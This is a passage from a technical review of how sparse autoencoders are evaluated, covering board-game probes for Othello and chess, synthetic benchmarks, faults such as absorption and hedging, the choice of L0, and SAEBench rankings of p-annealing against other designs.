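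The L1 penalty can lead an SAE to group discs even when the number of latents is unlimited. Joseph Bloom made this point in a comment on Aizi's results, saying that an SAE may learn "A and B" and "A without B" even if the network represents A itself. If A and B have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which cuts the penalty by 29%. At p = 0.2 the penalty falls from 2 to 1.07, a cut of 46%, so p-annealing favors grouping more strongly.

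A shortage of active latents cannot explain every miss. Aizi's first SAE had about 122 active latents per position, almost twice the number of squares, but found only nine properties. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs at similar L0 values, and their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Quaisley's SAEs, all trained on one layer of one network, each found between 1 and 45 properties. At least 45 properties at that layer could therefore each be detected by a single latent, and the SAEs that found fewer missed some of them.

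The number of discs also changes during the game, which is a problem for designs that fix the number of active latents. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) describes SAEs trained on a model of 6 × 6 Othello. In early experiments, Zhang found that TopK made the latents much harder to interpret, because it still activated k latents on simple positions near the start and end of the game. Zhang switched to JumpReLU, which lets the number of active latents vary.

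To distinguish poor training from an unsuitable loss, one could build a dictionary by hand from the probe's directions, with one latent for each disc, and calculate its training loss. If that loss is lower than the trained SAE's, training got stuck and a better optimiser might help. If it is higher, the SAE's latents suit the loss better than single-disc latents do, and longer training will not produce single-disc latents. In the example with paired squares, the hand-built dictionary would have the higher loss.

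### Single squares or patterns

Nanda and colleagues showed experimentally that Othello-GPT uses the board information that probes recover, but the network may not have a separate feature for each disc. Whether a move is legal depends on whole lines of squares. A network could have features for many such lines and none for single discs, and a linear probe could still locate a disc by adding up the features for the lines that include it.

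There is some evidence of such patterns in the model's neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the state of a square, the latest move or the discs that move flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

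They then tested whether these neurons affect the model's moves. For each square, they chose two different lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that responded to one of them. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where only the other line did. The neurons matter for particular lines, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the model must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

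Singh and colleagues also asked whether the model holds a second copy of the board. A linear probe needs two directions to separate the three states of a square. They trained such probes on activations after the sixth layer, using 50,000 games, and the probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. They then removed the two directions for each square from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random, and they concluded the board representation is unique.

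A score of 33% is chance only if the three states count equally. Averaged over a full game, about half of the squares are empty, so always answering "empty" would score well above 33%. Either the test weighted the states equally or the new probes did worse than a constant guess. Either way, little or no linearly readable information seems to have survived.

An SAE could have missed the probe's directions but found the same information elsewhere in the activations. The ablation makes this unlikely, because it suggests that a linear readout could not find the information anywhere else. It does not rule out a nonlinear copy, because the new probes were linear too. It also cannot detect copies that always agree. If a network wrote the same value along two perpendicular directions, a probe would usually learn the direction halfway between them, and removing that direction would erase both copies.

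The ablation also does not show that each square has its own feature. Suppose a network has no feature for disc A, only one for "A with B" and one for "A without B", which are equally common and have perpendicular directions. The activation is then (1, 0) or (0, 1) when A is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, so a probe can detect A perfectly by adding the two coordinates. Removing the probe's direction, (1, 1), turns the two cases with A into (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Their average is (0, 0), the same as without A, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can no longer detect A.

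An SAE that recovers this network's features exactly will have two latents that each detect A with a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The low recall is not an error in the SAE, because the network has no single feature for A. The high board reconstruction scores in both games are consistent with this explanation, as are the many latents that Karvonen and colleagues found for groups of pieces. However, those latents would look the same if the network stored single pieces and the sparsity penalty had grouped them. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence from the network itself, such as the tests on neurons.

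### Properties that need more than one direction

The state of an Othello square takes two directions because "mine", "yours" and "empty" form the corners of a triangle. This need not trouble an SAE, which can have one latent for each corner. Other properties have many values in a natural order, and a network may arrange them along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with such shapes, which they call manifolds. They describe three outcomes, illustrated here with days of the week arranged in a circle:

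- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents represents the whole circle, and their relative strengths give the position on it. No latent stands for a particular day.
- **Shattering:** each latent responds to one stretch of the circle, such as Wednesday.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping stretches respond at once, and no small group represents the circle.

The first experiment tested SAEs on artificial activations that combined points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The TopK SAEs had 512 latents, and the number allowed to be active varied. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, the SAEs spread each shape over redundant latents.

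Next they trained five SAE designs, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka, on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several properties, such as temperature, colour and year, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reproduced the shape. Even among SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance in activations, the reconstruction kept improving until the group had far more latents than the shape had dimensions. For the year property, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the final digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. The SAEs preserved the information, but it is hard to recognise from any one latent.

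Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs come from looking for single directions where the network uses curved shapes. This may well be true of properties such as a chess player's skill, which varies continuously and which a probe can partly read from the chess model. It is a weaker explanation for missed pieces, because a square has only a few discrete states, and splitting them among separate latents would produce detectors that score well on coverage.

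Boards may have another kind of structure that SAEs do not use. Cao and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes for Othello with a probe that describes each square by 52 numbers and each state by two, then combines them. This probe has 42% fewer parameters and reads the board from 104 dimensions, while separate probes for the 64 squares can use 128. Its accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary probes. The directions for different squares therefore seem to share some structure, such as a common way of marking a disc as "mine". An SAE has to learn each combination of square and owner separately. That may make the task harder, but the SAE can still have a latent for each combination.

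### Changes from one move to the next

A list of board state properties describes one position at a time, so it leaves out anything a network represents about the rules that connect positions. Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents such rules. They found 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. The probe's readings for the disc differed greatly after the two moves, so the model's representation of the board follows the flipping rule.

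They also replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a probe also had to identify the broken rule, it did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, even though the contents of a square are among the easiest things to read from the model. Representing a fact about the board is evidently different from representing that a move conflicts with it.

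They then tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples. For each move, the method measures how far the activation vector has shifted since the previous move and compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. It flags a move if the distances after it are unusually short compared with those before it. On the raw activations, the AUROC was 0.68. At the best cutoff, the method caught 66% of illegal moves and correctly accepted 68% of legal ones.

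Several of the eight SAE designs did better when distance was measured between latent activations instead. The Gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of 0.75. Coverage and board reconstruction would not show this advantage because they score each position separately.

However, the improvement does not show that any latent represents a rule, because the distance depends on all 8,192 latents together. The same change can also produce a larger distance between latent activations than between reconstructions. If one latent at strength 1 switches off and another with a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.9) switches on at the same strength, the latent activations move 1.41 but the reconstruction only 0.45. An SAE may therefore enlarge small changes, some of which happen to accompany illegal moves. Cao and colleagues describe the link between step length and illegal moves as a correlation and leave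 causal tests to later work.

### When people choose the properties

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on properties they chose, and that their list may leave out features that matter. An alternative is to start from the latents and ask what each one detects. Zhang did this on 6 × 6 Othello, using decision trees to predict from a large set of hand-made facts about the game when each latent would be active. The share of SAE latents that a tree could predict almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the sixth.

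Replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions hardly changed the share of legal moves, so Zhang attributes the unexplained latents to the network's own representations rather than to poor training. This does not follow, because an SAE can preserve a network's behaviour and still divide its activations into the wrong parts. Zhang also compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine many trees, and concluded that the hand-made facts were inadequate for 13–20% of the learned units. Starting from the latents lets a researcher discover combinations of facts that nobody had listed, but the facts themselves must already be in the hand-made set.

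Even so, an incomplete list of properties can support a fair comparison between training methods. If two SAEs are trained on the same activations, with the same width and a similar L0, they are scored against the same list and have the same unknown maximum score. The incomplete list therefore does little to weaken the comparison between p-annealing and L1. P-annealing had higher coverage even though the choice of properties probably worked against it, since a lower p rewards grouping pieces more strongly and coverage penalises grouping.

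This defence fails when two methods favour different units and the list contains only one kind. Take the network that stores "A with B" and "A without B" as separate, equally common features. One SAE recovers both. Another merges them into a single latent for A and loses the distinction. Their best F1 scores are:

| Property | SAE with both features | SAE with one latent for A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.00 |
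| A with B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| A without B | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the list contains only A, the SAE that lost information scores higher, 1.00 to 0.67. If it contains all three properties, the more faithful SAE scores higher, 0.89 to 0.78. Running more seeds or scoring more games would not correct the first ranking, because the error comes from leaving properties off the list.

Comparisons between layers or networks are also unreliable, even when all the SAEs are trained the same way. If a network represents single discs in its early layers and patterns in later ones, coverage of single discs will fall with depth however well the SAEs perform. And if researchers tune a method until it scores well on a particular list of properties, its lead may come from producing latents that suit that list. A second list that they did not use for tuning would help to show whether the lead is real.

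## Synthetic activations with every feature known

A program builds synthetic activations from a complete list of features, which avoids the gaps in a list of board properties. If an SAE misses a feature the program used, that feature was certainly present, but it may have been impossible to find.

### How a program generates activations

The activations follow the linear representation hypothesis by construction:

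x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

The directions d₁ to d_N are usually random unit vectors, b is a fixed offset, and most of the strengths c are zero on any one sample. The SAE trains on x alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the strengths in three steps. The program first draws a normally distributed random number for each feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a cutoff. A cutoff of 1.64 makes a feature fire on 5% of samples, and a cutoff of 0.25 makes it fire on 40%. If the numbers for two features are positively correlated, the features fire together more often than they would by chance, but each still fires on the same share of samples.

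The program next imposes a hierarchy by switching off any child feature whose parent is off. For example, "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent, "dog", does. It can also treat siblings as mutually exclusive and keep only one of them, chosen at random.

Finally, the program draws a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. A child's strength can depend on its parent's. For example, if "dog" fires at 6, compared with an average of 5, and the program draws 4 for "golden retriever", it multiplies the 4 by 6/5 to get 4.8. The activation is then 6 × d_dog + 4.8 × d_retriever + b.

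Elhage and colleagues introduced the basic set-up in 2022 by passing sparse artificial features through a very small autoencoder. Also in 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether SAEs could recover the feature directions used to generate such data, scoring each true feature by its similarity to the closest latent. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since analysed the set-up of Elhage and colleagues mathematically.

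### Scoring directions and firings

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the learned directions with the true ones. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine similarity, and averages the similarity over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of |cosine similarity|

The number of pairs is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Suppose latent 1 has a similarity of 0.9 with feature A and 0.8 with feature B, and latent 2 has 0.7 with A and 0.1 with B. Both latents are closest to A. Pairing latent 1 with A leaves latent 2 with B, for an average of 0.5. Pairing latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A gives an average of 0.75, which is the MCC.

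MCC doesn't measure whether a latent is active at the right times, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with the feature closest to it in direction and compare the samples on which the two are active. They compute an F1 score for each latent and average the scores over all latents. Because several latents can match the same feature, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report how many different features are matched. Coverage instead finds the best latent for each board property.

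### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built this way, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires on 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%. Frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, falling as a power of the feature's rank, much as word frequencies do in text. On average, about 34 features fire per sample. The hierarchy contains 10,880 of the features, arranged in 128 trees, and random correlations link the firings of different features.

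A feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google.

They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents. An ideal SAE of this width could still score 1 on both MCC and F1, since MCC averages over pairs and F1 over latents.

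The experiments covered five SAE designs: standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each SAE was trained on 200 million samples, and L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. The experiments did not include p-annealing, Gated SAEs or plain TopK.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so those features were linearly readable, and the SAEs failed to isolate some of them cleanly. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a cutoff for each probe to maximise F1 but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. Tuning a cutoff for each latent might narrow the gap.

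Ranking the SAEs by reconstruction gave nearly the opposite order. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1, while Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between, close to each other. In every design, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision.

This pattern largely held when the correlations, the firing rates or the depth of the hierarchy changed. The L1 SAEs, which did poorly on the standard benchmark, had the best MCC when each feature's strength varied widely, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. Every design's F1 fell in that test, because a weak firing is hard to tell from interference. The same test would be a good one for p-annealing, which keeps the L1 SAE's encoder but changes how the penalty treats strong and weak activations.

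### How Matching Pursuit benefits from overlap

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones have left over. When directions overlap, a wrong pick can leave a remainder that other latents fit almost perfectly. Take three features with these directions:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.8, 0.6)

If A and B fire at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). Its dot product is 1 with A, 1 with B and 1.4 with C, so the SAE picks C, which isn't present. Subtracting 1.4 × C leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The SAE then picks B at 0.16, leaving (−0.12, 0). These two latents reproduce 99.3% of the activation's squared length, but the SAE has used C instead of A and gives B a strength of 0.16 instead of 1.

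A TopK encoder that used the same directions and kept two latents would also choose C, but it would not reduce the other latent's activation to account for C. If the other latent is A, the reconstruction is (2.12, 0.84). The error is large, so training would push the weights away from this solution. The Matching Pursuit SAE has almost no error left to correct.

Random directions can reconstruct a vector better when there are more of them per dimension. Among 4,096 random directions unrelated to the true features, the best one captures about 1.7% of a vector's squared length in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256. If each later pick captured the same share of what remained, 25 picks would capture about 34% in 768 dimensions and 72% in 256.

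Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and therefore more overlap, explained variance fell for every SAE design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose while MCC and F1 fell. They suggest this may be why simple one-pass encoders are hard to beat, even though a more elaborate encoder can find better reconstructions.

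### Absorption

Two other faults come from the structure of the data. Absorption can occur when one feature fires only if another does. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to detect US cities but doesn't fire for New York or Detroit, which have their own latents.

The earlier "dog" and "golden retriever" latents are another example. Suppose "dog" fires on 100 samples and "golden retriever" fires on 30 of them. Leaving the "dog" latent off for golden retrievers lowers the average number of active latents per sample from 1.3 to 1.0, and the direction of the "golden retriever" latent becomes the sum of the two features' directions.

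The "dog" latent now misses 30 of the 100 dogs, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 is 0.82. Its direction is still correct, so comparing directions would not reveal the fault. The "golden retriever" latent is active on exactly the right samples, but its cosine similarity with its own feature is only 0.71 if the two features are perpendicular and equally strong. An evaluation therefore needs both MCC and F1 to detect the whole fault.

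The sparsity penalty causes absorption, which is worse in wider SAEs because they have room for the specific latents. In principle, p-annealing should make absorption more likely for the same reason that it favours grouping discs.

### Hedging

Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and some of the features are correlated. A latent for one feature then includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. The reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes hedging.

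Chanin and colleagues demonstrate this with a single latent and two perpendicular features. The parent fires alone on 20% of samples and together with its child on 5%, always at strength 1. Suppose that the encoder and decoder share one direction, at an angle θ from the parent's direction towards the child's. Ignoring the offsets, the average squared error is

0.20 × sin²θ + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2θ)

If the latent points at the parent, θ is 0 and the error is 0.050. The lowest error is 0.038, at θ of about 13°, where the latent's cosine similarity is 0.97 with the parent and 0.23 with the child. In their experiment, the trained latent also contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the child fires only when the parent does, so including the child does not make the latent active more often.

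Correlation without a hierarchy is enough to cause hedging:

- If the features fire together more often than chance, the latent includes some of the missing feature. A strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak.
- If they fire together less often than chance, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger L1 penalty does not help.
- If they fire independently, the latent is correct, but the decoder's fixed offset takes on some of the missing feature.

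The SAE learned both correlated features correctly when it had two latents. A wider dictionary therefore reduces hedging, but it makes absorption more likely when the features form a hierarchy.

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how much the old decoder directions changed along the new ones. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features have their own latents. The change was much larger in narrow SAEs, but it exceeded the level expected from random directions even in SAEs with 65,536 latents.

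Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own and so behaves like a very narrow SAE. In a small test with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues gave the first group's loss a weight of 0.25, and the two faults nearly cancelled out. They do not expect one weight to work for every feature in a language model. The hierarchy and correlations in SynthSAEBench, and its four features for every latent, make both faults more likely.

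### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training caused the latents for the other four features to each take on part of the feature they were correlated with.

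A larger test had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. In an SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0, so a comparison based on sparsity and reconstruction would favor the incorrect dictionary. They also prove that when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so more training would move the SAE away from it.

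An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others remained correct. A similar asymmetry appeared when L0 changed during training. SAEs that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This is mildly encouraging for p-annealing if its L0 falls during training, as it should when the pressure on weak activations increases. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and p-annealing would still have to end at the right L0.

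The large test gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, so it had no superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested a small model whose features overlap. The model represented 22 of them well. The table shows results for TopK SAEs allowed increasing numbers of active latents. A feature counts as recovered if a latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

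| Active latents | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

The loss fell by a factor of more than 30 while the SAEs went from recovering every feature to recovering about one in nine. At an L0 of about 4, L1 SAEs recovered 77% of the features. These figures are averages over three seeds.

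A language model has no known L0 to aim for, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes comparing the decoder directions with each other. Latents that mix the same features should overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at predicting labelled properties of text near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. The method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, as the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range. A single correct value may not exist, because some latents might need to be active more often and others less often.

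### A test without correlations or a hierarchy

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed most of these difficulties. They used 3,200 features that fire independently, with no hierarchy, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents. About 20 features fire per sample, so they set the SAEs' L0 to 20. The feature directions are random vectors in 100 dimensions, and most feature strengths are close to 1.

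In one of the two versions tested, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. In the other, firing rates range from about 6% down to three in a million. The table shows the share of features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one latent.

| Design | Equal firing rates | Unequal firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
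| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

The results with unequal rates would look better if each firing counted equally instead of each feature, because the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. Under the distribution of rates that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have found nearly all the features that fire often. It would still be of little use to a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one linked to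 an unusual but dangerous behaviour.

### Were the features recoverable?

The test with equal firing rates has far more crowded directions than SynthSAEBench, which makes the failures on it less surprising, even though the test seems easy. The table compares the two designs, and its last two rows are estimates for random directions.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
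| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Features firing per sample | 34 | 20 |
| Firing features per dimension | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to nearest neighbour | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Firing features L1 can usually identify | about 140 | about 16 |

Classical theory offers several limits to compare these numbers with. A theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad covers every possible code with a known dictionary. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, a code is guaranteed to be the sparsest one that fits if it has fewer than

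(1 + 1/μ) / 2

active features. However one arranges 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.098. The guarantee can therefore cover at most five active features, far fewer than 20. For SynthSAEBench the corresponding maximum is 14, compared with 34. Both tests fall outside the guarantee, but this does not make recovery impossible, because the theorem has to allow for the worst combination of features.

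The last row of the table describes typical combinations instead. It comes from a standard compressed sensing formula that assumes random directions, non-negative strengths and very large problems. With the dictionary known and no noise, L1 should usually identify up to about 16 firing features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, slightly fewer than the 20 that fire. In SynthSAEBench, the number of firing features is well below the limit. An exhaustive search could in principle identify the firing features in both, since each has more dimensions than firing features.

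An SAE's encoder has a harder task because it computes every latent in one pass. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, active features have a true strength of about 1, and interference adds a typical error of √(20/100), or about 0.45, to each reading. Some of the 3,180 inactive features will have high readings by chance. If an encoder used the true directions and kept the 20 highest readings, only about 7 would belong to features that had fired.

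This suggests that even the successful TopK SAE may have been active on many of the wrong samples. Korznikov and colleagues scored directions, not firings, so their 99.9% cannot confirm or rule this out. It does show that the directions could be learned when firing rates were equal. The other three designs therefore failed on the same data because of their training methods or settings, not because the directions were impossible to learn from it.

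Limits that assume a known dictionary also don't account for the difficulty of learning it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Wu and Yu's result that the true dictionary is a local optimum if the number of active features is at most on the order of 1/μ². For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, μ is about 0.5, so 1/μ² is about 4. The exact limit depends on a constant, but 20 active features is well above that scale.

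Researchers have begun to prove similar theorems about SAEs themselves. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as full only if the SAE with the lowest loss reproduces every true feature, ignoring their order and any unused latents. Its theory assumes that features fire independently and equally often, so it would apply more naturally to the equal-rate test than to SynthSAEBench.

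*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theorem that if two trained SAEs both reconstruct every activation to within a small error, and several other conditions hold, their dictionaries and latent activations must nearly agree. One condition is that each latent activation is the best possible value for the set of active latents, which shrinkage would violate. The theorem would connect an SAE to the true features only if the true features met the same conditions. SAEs that leave 29% of the variance unexplained are also far from meeting the small-error condition.

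Shi and colleagues discuss another theorem that requires the number of latents to equal the number of dimensions. This requirement rules out superposition, the main reason for using an SAE. They also warn that an SAE will return a reconstruction even when the features violate the assumptions behind such proofs, so successful training is not evidence that a theorem applies.

### Conflicting rankings

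SynthSAEBench ranks Matryoshka first for recovering features, but Korznikov and colleagues found it among the worst designs. Differences in data cannot fully explain this disagreement, because they also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, limiting the SAEs to 20 or 100 active latents.

| Design | Similarity at L0 = 20 | Similarity at L0 = 100 |
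|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

TopK again did best and Matryoshka worst. Every design did better with 100 active latents than with 20, although about 34 features fire on average. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

The two studies may have used dictionaries of different widths. An SAE with 4,096 latents could hardly average 0.83 over all 16,384 features, because it has only one latent for every four features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore probably used wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead of features. Width could change the ranking, because a wider SAE is likely to show less hedging and more absorption.

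Training details could matter as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term to their Matryoshka SAEs to revive dead latents separately in each nested group, and found that it improved the results, especially at low L0. They also tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data. They left out plain TopK, so we can't tell from their ranking whether it would have beaten Matryoshka under their conditions.

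Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's lead means much for language models. On Gemma-2-2b, TopK did not clearly outperform versions of itself with partly random weights, and they attribute its success on generated data to the simplicity of that data. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

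## p-annealing and its rivals on language models

On chess and Othello, p-annealing improved on a plain L1 penalty and roughly matched Gated SAEs. Checking whether this holds for text is harder because nobody can determine from a sentence alone what a language model represents at each word. Researchers have instead tested latents on tasks with labelled text and, for a few narrow cases, built a set of reference features by hand.

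### The SAEBench comparison

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained seven SAE designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, p-annealing, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six sparsity levels, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which re-evaluates these SAEs, reports 252 in total, one for each combination of design, model, width and sparsity level. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The set does not include the Gated-Annealed SAE from the chess study.

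Each SAE gets eight scores.

| Score | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures next-token prediction |
| Automated interpretability | Has GPT-4o mini describe a latent, then use the description to predict which of 14 texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classifies texts, for example by language or the author's profession, using only the most relevant latent |
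| Absorption | Checks whether the main latents for a word's first letter miss cases that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and measures accuracy on that subject and on others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes latents for an irrelevant attribute from a biased classifier |
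| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the latents for one class and checks that probes for other classes still work |

Sparse probing is the metric closest to coverage, since both are based on the best single latent for a named property. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, far fewer than the 768 piece placements in chess. It also averages each latent's activation over a whole text, so a latent can score well without responding to the right word.

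SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The test then zeroes the SAE latents most closely linked to gender (20 in the main results) and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of people. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.72, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 0.90, the SAE has closed 0.12 of the 0.30 gap and scores 0.4.

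The absorption test uses a linear probe trained for each letter. Suppose the activation for "snake" has a component of 1 along the probe's direction for "starts with S". If the main S latent supplies 0.6 of this and a latent for snakes supplies 0.4, absorption on that word is 0.4. The published score is 1 minus the average absorption, so higher is better.

### Where p-annealing ranks

The paper plots the scores and describes the main rankings in words, so the order of the designs is clearer than the gaps between them. These results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

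| Score | Result for p-annealing |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Sixth of seven, ahead of plain ReLU |
| Loss recovered, L0 from 100 to 500 | Still behind the other designs, along with plain ReLU |
| Absorption | Better than plain ReLU and Gated |
| SCR, RAVEL and TPP | Better than plain ReLU |

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. As in the games, p-annealing beat the L1 penalty. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealed ones, as they had in chess. The text comparison added four newer designs, and all of them recovered more loss than p-annealing.

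Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead was clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same combination of good latents and mediocre reconstruction on synthetic data. Plain ReLU SAEs unexpectedly did best on single-latent sparse probing when more than 200 latents were active.

The absorption result is surprising, because a lower p strengthens the incentive to let one specific latent stand in for a general one. Shrinkage may explain part of p-annealing's advantage over L1. The test counts any shortfall in the main latents, however small, as possible absorption if other latents make up some of it. Suppose shrinkage lowers the main S latent's contribution from 1 to 0.8, and two weakly active latents each add 0.05 in the same direction. The absorption score is then 0.1/0.9, or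 about 0.11, even though the main latent is active on the word. Less shrinkage and fewer weak activations would lower this score without changing which words the main latent detects. However, Gated SAEs also correct shrinkage, so shrinkage does not explain why p-annealing did better than they did.

The evidence has other limitations, even with 252 SAEs. Each combination has only one SAE, so the comparison has no repeated seeds, although a lead that holds across several sparsity levels is unlikely to be luck. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using SCR and TPP at all. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results followed the same trends as on Gemma, but absorption, sparse probing, SCR and TPP showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents spelling, professions and similar concepts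 too weakly for these tests. That doubt does not apply to a chess model whose board state a linear probe can read almost perfectly.

### Dead latents

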